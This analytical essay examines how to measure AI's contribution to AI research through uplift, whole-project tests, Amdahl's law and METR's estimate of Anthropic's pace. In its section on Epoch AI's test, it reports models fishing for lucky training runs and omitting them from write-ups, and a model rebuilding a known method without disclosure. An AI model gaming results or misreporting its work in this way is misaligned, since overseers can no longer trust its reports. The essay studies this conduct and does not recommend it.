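Uplift on new tasks has grown ninefold, while uplift on old tasks has grown by 9% and cannot exceed 2 while Y takes 10 hours. A forecaster would predict explosive productivity growth by extrapolating from new tasks, but an imminent end to progress by extrapolating from old ones.

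## Whole research projects

Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, so a person always does part of the research. Counting whole projects is a stricter test, because a project counts as automated only if AI alone takes it from a research question to a result that experts would accept. In the main tests of 2026, models did much of the work that AI research requires but did not complete any project to that standard.

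### What a project includes

A task list is written after somebody has decided what needs doing. A research project also includes choosing which ideas to try and judging whether the results answer the question. Between those two steps, the most useful thing a researcher does may be to notice a dead end. A researcher who drops a bad idea after three working days instead of twenty saves 17 days, but would look less productive by a count of completed tasks.

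Epoch AI's task list includes some of these decisions, but with a separate rating for each. In a project, an early mistake affects everything that follows, so a researcher who picks an unsuitable dataset can do every later task perfectly and still have nothing worth publishing.

Choosing the question seems to be especially hard for agents. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. People still had some influence, because the kind of research changed with the one or two sentences they used to set the research area.

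*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that a generic prompt can hide the expertise people used to choose the problem, train the model and verify the solution. For its result on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic reports that an employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematics to the model. But mathematicians had long agreed that the problem was important, and a computer can check a proof. In AI research, people often don't agree on which problems are important and can't check results by computer.

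It also matters which experts have to accept the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AI systems got papers past conference reviewers in 2025. One of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above a workshop's threshold, and a paper by another system, Zochi, got into a leading language conference with some human help. However, reviewers are inconsistent. Two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones.

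### Questions that researchers had already answered

Kirgis and colleagues avoided these problems by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that people can control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect when new data have made a certain kind of model less accurate.

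For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit, chips for experiments and full internet access. The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

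The agents' first ideas also resembled the authors' own early ones, but the agents did badly once those ideas ran into trouble. On the personality question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. When AI reviewers repeatedly judged their papers not good enough, both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. They finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

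Epoch AI ran a similar test with a numerical score, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. But Sol's method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from exploiting chance. Correcting for both, Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older methods. In a longer report with the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%.

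Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck. In its notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A count of experiments per researcher would have included all of these runs.

Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating, even when they repeated one of their questions with Sol. That agent also failed to produce a novel result, but it honestly reported a negative finding. The assignments may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by luck, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a research paper, in which an agent can report that an idea didn't work.

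In Epoch AI's test, two newer models couldn't match the SDPO paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Agents can therefore run experiments without being able to make a new method work. Making one work may take many small decisions about what to adjust.

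Fable 5's 2% may understate what the underlying model could do, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D. Kirgis and colleagues excluded it from their tests for that reason. The limits can't have affected all research equally, though. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models try to train a small language model in fewer steps, Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest. That task had a fixed measure of success, and none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

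### Epoch AI's own work and freelance projects

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its staff's jobs. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI three pieces of work: rebuilding an interactive website, writing an article from existing data and publishing a finished article. AI failed at all three. Ho made about forty comments on the draft article over two rounds and still preferred to rewrite it from scratch, so a mostly finished piece of work can save no time.

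Epoch AI has since turned this into a regular test. The tasks are smaller than a research project, but graders judge the finished work by the same standard as an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the graders' criteria on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into practical experiments.

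*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, in November, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. The result looks slightly better with a lower threshold, since two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

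If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in a month while the number of tasks at the employee standard stayed at zero. That zero is partly due to how the tasks were chosen. Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will keep showing zero, no matter how much of the original work AI takes over.

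The Remote Labor Index applies a similar pass-or-fail standard to paid freelance work, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety explains that a project passes if human evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

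When the index was launched in 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of its projects, or 6. By July 2026, Fable 5 had passed 16.1%, or about 39, which was about twice the score of Opus 4.8, as The Decoder reported. But the index is only a loose guide to research. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The client has already decided what to ask for, and that decision can be the hardest part of research.

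### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. The announcement doesn't conflict with these results, because by OpenAI's definition the intern only has to do well-defined tasks under human direction, not whole projects.

In a well-defined task, a person has already decided what to find out and what would count as an answer. When the agent works under human direction, a person can also correct it along the way, as happened in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The definition therefore leaves out most of what went wrong in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Their agents could have been good interns on the same two projects if the researchers who wrote the papers had told them which datasets to use and when to start again.

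The definition also doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, or how many of its tasks must be ones that would take a skilled researcher days. Fortune notes that OpenAI judged the goal by its own metrics. An outsider could accept all of OpenAI's data and still disagree about whether it had reached the goal.

OpenAI's next goal is closer to whole projects, but its wording has varied. In October 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described a fully automated researcher that could handle entire projects. OpenAI now describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". A system that needed human help to complete half of its projects might meet the second description but not the first. Forecasts of when OpenAI will reach this goal should specify how much help is allowed, what success rate is required and who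 judges the results.

### Why project success stays low and then jumps

The invented project in the first section had 24 tasks. Suppose an agent attempts all of them, has the same chance of success at each, and ruins the project if it fails at any. It would complete 29% of such projects (0.95²⁴) if it were 95% reliable per task, and 79% if it were 99% reliable.

Those four percentage points of reliability add 50 points to project success, while raising per-task reliability from 80% to 90% adds less than eight. Someone who counted only finished projects would therefore see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, even if the agent improved steadily.

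The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never repairs them. The table shows what happens when each assumption is wrong.

| Success per task | Independent failures, no repair | All failures in half of the projects | Agent notices 80% of failures and retries once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 8% | 50% | 51% |
| 95% | 29% | 54% | 75% |
| 99% | 79% | 81% | 95% |

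In the third column, the agent never fails in half the projects and fails twice as often as average in the other half. Real failures probably cluster like this to some extent, since METR found that GPT-5 solved some tasks on every attempt and others on none. Clustering makes the jump smaller because the agent can complete the projects that suit it long before the others.

Differences between tasks in the same project have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent succeeds at 23 of the tasks 99.5% of the time but chooses a good research direction only 10% of the time. Its average reliability is 96%, but it completes only 9% of projects. Perfect reliability on the other 23 tasks would raise this to just 10%, while choosing a good direction half the time would raise it to 45%. Much of the evidence from AI research shows this pattern of strong engineering and weak judgement.

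Repair can make a large difference too. An agent that notices 80% of its failures and gets one more try at each would complete 75% of projects instead of 29%, even if its first attempts got no better. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at some kinds of repair: they fixed their servers, and in five cases the main agent caught false results from agents working for it.

Mistakes of judgement are harder to notice because nothing crashes. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Agents also don't always fix the problems that are noticed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws in the two rejected papers, but the agents didn't fix them.

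Unlike a chain, a real project can also succeed when some of its tasks fail. A badly drawn figure rarely ruins a paper, and a researcher whose first method fails can often answer the question with another. But an agent could succeed at every task and correctly answer a question nobody cares about.

The pass rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1%. If each project were a chain of 24 tasks, with independent failures and no repair, that increase would require reliability per task to rise only from 86% to 93%. Halving the remaining failure rate per task would then raise the pass rate to 41%. If failures are clustered rather than independent, the next increase could be much smaller, so a forecaster would need to know which projects fail and why.

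### Few projects and expensive graders

Testing whole projects takes a lot of work, and each project yields only one pass-or-fail result. If an agent fails two out of two projects, its true success rate could still be as high as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Failing 11 out of 11 would lower that limit to 24%. The Remote Labor Index is much more precise. It has 240 projects, so its margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

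Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading takes an expert days. But the agents failed in similar ways in all five runs, including pilots and the repeat with Sol. The run records are stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the two rejections alone. However, the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

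AI graders would be cheaper, but nobody has shown that they are good enough. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, but none of the drafts was good, so this doesn't show that it could recognise a good paper. Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, so replacing the experts with models could make agents look more capable than they are.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair. The two papers took months of work, while the agents had six days. SDPO also worked, and human attempts that fail often never become papers. Researchers could correct for this by giving skilled people the same questions, time and computing power as the agents. Some of those people would probably fail too, and the difference in success rates would be better evidence about automation than the agents' failures alone.

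### Speeding up research without finishing a project

AI could speed up research greatly without ever finishing a project alone. Fable 5 achieved almost nothing in Epoch AI's test, but people in METR's pilot worked 1.8 times as fast with it as with the older Opus 4.6. A model can be useful even if a person has to supply the judgement it lacks. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit progress, and that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of that development consists of improving a known score, agents may already have the skills that matter most.

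The main reply is that only measuring whole projects shows where AI lacks judgement. In other units, when a researcher tells an agent to drop a bad idea, the agent's later code and experiments still count as AI's work. The two rejected papers would also have looked impressive in most other units, with hundreds of experiments and all of the engineering done by agents.

Which side is right depends on the forecast. The share of projects that AI finishes alone is a poor guide to how much faster researchers will work next year, because it can stay near zero while people get much more done. It is more relevant to predicting when a company could do research with hardly any researchers. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that researchers will hand over entire projects and only judge the results, which is close to what Kirgis and colleagues tested.

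Having an agent attempt whole projects and a researcher check the results could be worthwhile even at a low success rate, if checking is quick. Suppose a project takes a researcher 60 working days by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes two days. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the researcher spends 20 days checking for each success, a third of the time the project would take by hand. Ignoring the cost of computing power, the arrangement is worthwhile if more than one attempt in 30 succeeds. But if the researcher has to rerun experiments because the write-ups are misleading, and each check takes ten days, more than one attempt in six has to succeed. Making write-ups accurate enough to check in two days instead of ten would save as much of the researcher's time per success as a fivefold increase in the success rate.

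## From a share of the work to the pace of AI progress

A company that cannot hand any whole project to AI may still use it to improve its models much faster. The speedup depends on what share of the work AI accelerates, by how much, and whether doing more of the faster work can make up for the slow work that remains.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system, and the same reasoning applies to research. Suppose that a piece of work takes one unit of time, and that AI makes a share *s* of it *k* times as fast. That part now takes *s*/*k*, while the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The work as a whole therefore gets faster by a factor of

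1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. If AI did that half instantly, the overall speedup would be only 2 times.

For research, *s* has to be a share of everything that takes time, including time when nobody is working. The first section's invented project took a researcher 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, an uplift of 1.8. If the project also includes 60 hours of waiting for experiments, which AI does not shorten, it takes 140 hours from start to finish without AI and 104 with it, so the pace rises by a factor of 140/104, or 1.35. Even if agents did all of the researcher's work instantly, the pace would rise by a factor of only 140/60, or 2.3.

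Researchers don't usually sit idle while an experiment runs, but working on something else only helps if there are spare chips. Suppose the researcher always has another project to turn to, and the chips can run only one project at a time. Without AI, the researcher is the constraint and finishes a project every 80 hours. With AI, the researcher could finish one every 44 hours, but each project still occupies the chips for 60 hours. The gain is 80/60, or 1.33, and more uplift would add nothing until the company bought more chips.

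### When fast work can replace slow work

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, more of one kind can sometimes make up for less of another. A team that can write ten times as much code might test twenty rough ideas instead of thinking hard about which two to test.

Economists describe this with a parameter, *θ*, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace another. If people put the same effort into each kind of work as before, the gain is

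((1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*).

When *θ* = 1, the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. As *θ* approaches 0, the gain approaches *k*^*s* (the Cobb–Douglas case). When *θ* = −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The table shows the gain when AI speeds up half of the work.

| Speed-up of that half | Perfect substitutes | Cobb–Douglas | Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
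| 10 times | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 10 | 2.0 |

When AI only doubles the speed of some tasks, the choice of formula makes little difference to the estimated pace of progress. If AI speeds up that same share of the work a hundredfold, the estimates range from 2 to 50 times the original pace. Forecasters therefore can't learn much from the early years of automation about which formula is right, even though their long-range predictions depend on it.

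### Jones's model

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies this reasoning to research in general. A laboratory has a fixed budget and many tasks, some of which machines (including AI) can do. Its progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, *θ*. Jones cites an earlier study in which Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated *θ* for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. *θ* appeared to be negative in every field and was about −1 in the median field. However, that study looked at how differences between people, not machines, affect results.

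The table shows how much progress would initially speed up in some of Jones's examples. They assume that *θ* is −1 and that machines start with a third of research spending and half of the tasks.

| Change | Gain in pace |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at half of their current tasks | 1.44 |
| Machines become infinitely productive at all of their current tasks | 2.25 |
| Machines take over every human task, but are no more productive than now | 2.25 |
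| Infinitely productive machines also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive machines also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

If machines became infinitely productive at their current tasks, Amdahl's law would give 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, instead of 2.25. The second figure is higher because Jones lets the laboratory reallocate its budget. Once the machines cost next to nothing to use, the laboratory can spend their third of the budget on people, which buys 1.5 times as much human work. Multiplying this by the 1.5 from Amdahl's law gives 2.25.

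Under these assumptions, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold gain became possible, no matter how intelligent it was. Beyond that point, AI could be much less intelligent and still reach the same gain if it took over more tasks. If AI took over 60% of human tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive to reach a tenfold gain, but at 80% they would have to become only about 10 times as productive.

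Jones's figures are not forecasts for AI companies. The one-third share comes from statistics on research in general, and AI companies probably spend a much larger share on chips. The gains could also shrink over time if each discovery makes the next one harder to find. The most useful result for forecasters may be how much the last human tasks matter, since automating 90% of tasks instead of 25% raises the limit from 4 to 225.

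### Computing power as a bottleneck

The main candidate for a bottleneck in AI research is computing power, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress on software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

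This is a Cobb–Douglas formula, so more labour always helps, even with the same number of chips. If researchers got 3.5 times as much done, progress would double, since 3.5^0.55 is 2.0. Kwa also guesses that doubling the overall pace of AI R&D would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic's staff reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview while the company put the model's effect on overall R&D "well short of" 2. A fourfold uplift would give 2.1 by the formula, and Anthropic thinks the staff's figure of four was somewhat too high.

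Amdahl's law would give a very different result. If labour accounted for 55% of the time and AI did not shorten the rest, doubling the pace would require an 11-fold uplift, and no uplift could raise the pace by more than a factor of 2.2. The dispute over computing power is largely about which of these formulas is closer to the truth.

One argument for Cobb–Douglas is that good researchers can get more out of the same chips by testing ideas on small models, stopping hopeless runs early and choosing experiments more carefully. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, which researchers can discover only by doing the large run. Computing power may therefore limit progress only a little at first, then more as researchers use up the easy savings. Chan and colleagues expect computing power could dampen the acceleration, but think at least some speed-up is plausible.

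### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure the pace of AI progress at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

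| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

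Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The internal models make that hard to believe. But some of the increase could still be a jump, since dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. The distinction matters because a forecaster can extrapolate a faster rate but has no reason to expect another jump.

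METR's tentative figure of 80% for AI's contribution applies only to the current acceleration, and METR thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But training compute may not include the chips researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

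Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. If labour and computing power for research had both grown by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the resulting speed-up. If other causes had also produced 20% of the total speed-up, labour would account for 55% of the remaining 80%, or 44% of the total.

Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused the acceleration from those chips too. It is still useful for a forecast to separate this indirect effect from the direct effect of faster researchers, since a chip shortage could stop the indirect effect without affecting the direct one.

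Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind this finding is also redacted.

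### A point on an index is also a unit

The figure of 1.9 compares two growth rates in points, so it means progress has nearly doubled only if a point is worth the same throughout the scale. Suppose a company's best model goes from 120 to 130 points in one year and from 130 to 150 in the next. Progress has doubled in points. If each point above 130 represents half as much improvement as a point below it, the pace has not changed. If a model's usefulness doubles with every ten points, the second year's gain is six times the first year's. All three interpretations rank the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the ranking which is right.

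A forecaster's estimate of how much AI progress sped up in 2024 also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. But it found no acceleration on an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, possibly because this benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't focused on in training.

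The acceleration of 2024 also suggests another explanation for METR's result. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Anthropic may have been benefiting from the same training method a year later, rather than from AI doing its research.

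This would explain why each company sped up only once, and why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. It is less clear why those causes would have kept progress at the faster rate a year later, but Anthropic's redactions include METR's evidence on that point.

### Pretraining loss as a second unit

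Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens.

In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability OpenAI's best model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before that date and has risen by about 17% a year since.

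OpenAI's 7.1 and Anthropic's 1.9 are in different units, so they don't show that OpenAI is speeding up almost four times as much. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how far apart the units can be. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Anthropic's index is currently growing by 29 points a year, according to dprkay, and at that rate a 22-point gain would take about nine months.

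Measured by loss, OpenAI made hardly any progress for most of the period since 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. This makes the factor of 7.1 look less dramatic, because dividing by a very slow earlier rate produces a large ratio. If the earlier rate had been 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of 3.5.

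In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests an explanation for the sudden change that doesn't depend on AI having done much of the research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. A model from about March 2026, around the time of the break, reportedly combined two years of research. Fixing the earlier problems, applying the accumulated ideas and using chips that were already available could have produced several large improvements within a few months. If so, the faster rate should fade once OpenAI has caught up.

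The measurements may also be less comparable than they seem. OpenAI's sample of text is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so changing the tokens can change the average loss even if the model predicts the text equally well.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out everything that models learn from reinforcement learning, including much of their ability to write code and solve scientific problems.

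### Comparing shares of the work with the pace

Given an estimate of the pace, we can check which shares of the work are consistent with it. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law would give a pace of 1/(1 − *s*) times the pace without AI. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's figures from August and September.

| Measure | Share | Implied pace |
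|---|---|---|
| Work that AI does autonomously | 0% | 1.0 |
| Work that AI leads | 26% | 1.35 |
| Work on which AI at least collaborates | over 90% | over 10 |
| Code contributions | over 90% | over 10 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their calculation is roughly that the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and that AI accounts for 80% of that 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. A pace of 1.7 corresponds to a share of the work of 1 − 1/1.7, or 41%.

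The share of work that AI leads is much closer to this than the share of code is. The difference between 26% and 41% is too small to mean much. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would imply a pace of about 1.3 from AI alone, and a share of 24%. The upper end of its main interval, 2.8, would imply a share of 59%.

Several assumptions behind the comparison are doubtful, and correcting them would move the result in different directions:

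- AI-led work is not instant, because people still make requests and check results. If it went five times as fast, 26% would give a pace of only 1.26.
- AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead. If the 64% of work at "collaborates" went 1.5 times as fast, and the AI-led work five times as fast, the total would be about 1.7.
- The index covers tasks, not hours of waiting, and a share of tasks need not be a share of the time.
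- Research takes months to affect a finished model. The models that METR assessed in October partly reflect work from May, when AI led 12%, which would imply a pace of 1.14.
- AI was already helping during METR's earlier period, so 1.9 is not a comparison with research without AI.

The figures for code fail the test mainly because code is only part of the work. If AI had instantly done 90% of the coding in the invented project and none of the other work, the project would have gone only 1.26 times as fast, counting the 60 hours of waiting.

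However, a different model makes the 90% figures look plausible again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubled pace of progress to the uplift researchers must be getting. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which AI doesn't directly speed up. If they account for a third to a half of it, the rest has to come 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

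Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If it matters about as much as labour, the uplift has to be the square of the gain, or 4 to 9. Cotra then raises this to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

A tenfold uplift means that people save 90% of their time. METR's result is therefore consistent with AI doing 41% of the work if Amdahl's law applies to everything, and with AI saving 90% of human hours if Cotra's assumptions are right. The comparison rules out AI doing 90% of everything that takes time, including waiting for chips, but it can't show whether AI saves researchers 40% of their hours or 90%.

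Cotra's tenfold uplift means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to colleagues. This is more demanding than matching the output of ten times as many people, because those people would have to coordinate and couldn't do the steps of one project at the same time. Redwood Research defines uplift similarly, as how much faster employees would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off.

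### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Google might not have noticed a modest effect from AI. AI made about 12% of Google's code changes without human help. If those changes were 12% of all the work, and AI did them instantly, the pace would rise by a factor of 1.14 under Amdahl's law. METR's main interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a method with similar precision could easily miss a 14% gain. AI also helps with the other 88% of changes, which could make its total effect larger.

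The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means that AI helps build its successors, a much weaker condition than the full autonomy in Anthropic's definition.

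The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major factor in its progress without accelerating it. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after the October report. To help distinguish these explanations, Google could publish its index over time, along with how much computing power and human labour went into each model.

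### What companies could measure instead

Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that companies regularly record several of the quantities these calculations need. Among measures of the extent of automation, they consider it fairly easy to track the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power between uses, and capital's share of research spending. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more effort. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures, possibly publishing only industry totals, and that outsiders estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources.

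Knowing how computing power is divided would help settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR, because it would show how much the supply of chips for experiments had grown. Capital's share of spending appears directly in Jones's model. If machines receive a third of the budget, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 3%. At an AI company, that share would have to be broken down further, since a smarter model doesn't make the chips that run an experiment faster.

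Records of researchers' time could be the most informative, because uplift can be calculated from them without guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. In the invented project, choosing and designing takes 16 hours with or without AI, so its share of the researcher's time rises from 16/80, or 20%, to 16/44, or 36%. Dividing 36% by 20% gives the uplift, 1.8. The same method gives the increase in pace. Waiting for experiments takes 60 hours either way, so its share of the project's total time rises from 60/140, or 43%, to 60/104, or 58%, and dividing 58% by 43% gives 1.35.

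The method requires a part of the work that still takes the same time per project. If researchers used some of the time they saved to plan more carefully, planning would take up more of their week and the calculation would overstate the uplift. If AI also helped with planning, the calculation would understate it. Tracking several activities would make such changes easier to notice. A company that starts keeping these records now could measure how much next year's models add, but to measure the total effect of AI, it would need records from before it used agents.

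## How forecasts change with the unit they extrapolate

To turn a measurement of automation into a date, a forecaster has to choose a curve for extending it and a threshold at which research counts as automated. The unit limits both choices. For example, a time horizon can keep doubling, but a share of the work can't exceed 100%, so the two need different curves. The calculations below illustrate how much these choices matter and are not meant as forecasts.

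### One starting point, many dates

Suppose that the 50% time horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, which was METR's minimum estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it reaches *T* hours after

*D* × log₂(*T*/16) months.

A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
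|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, from METR's November update | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 131 days, the trend since 2023 | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 7 months, METR's original trend | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

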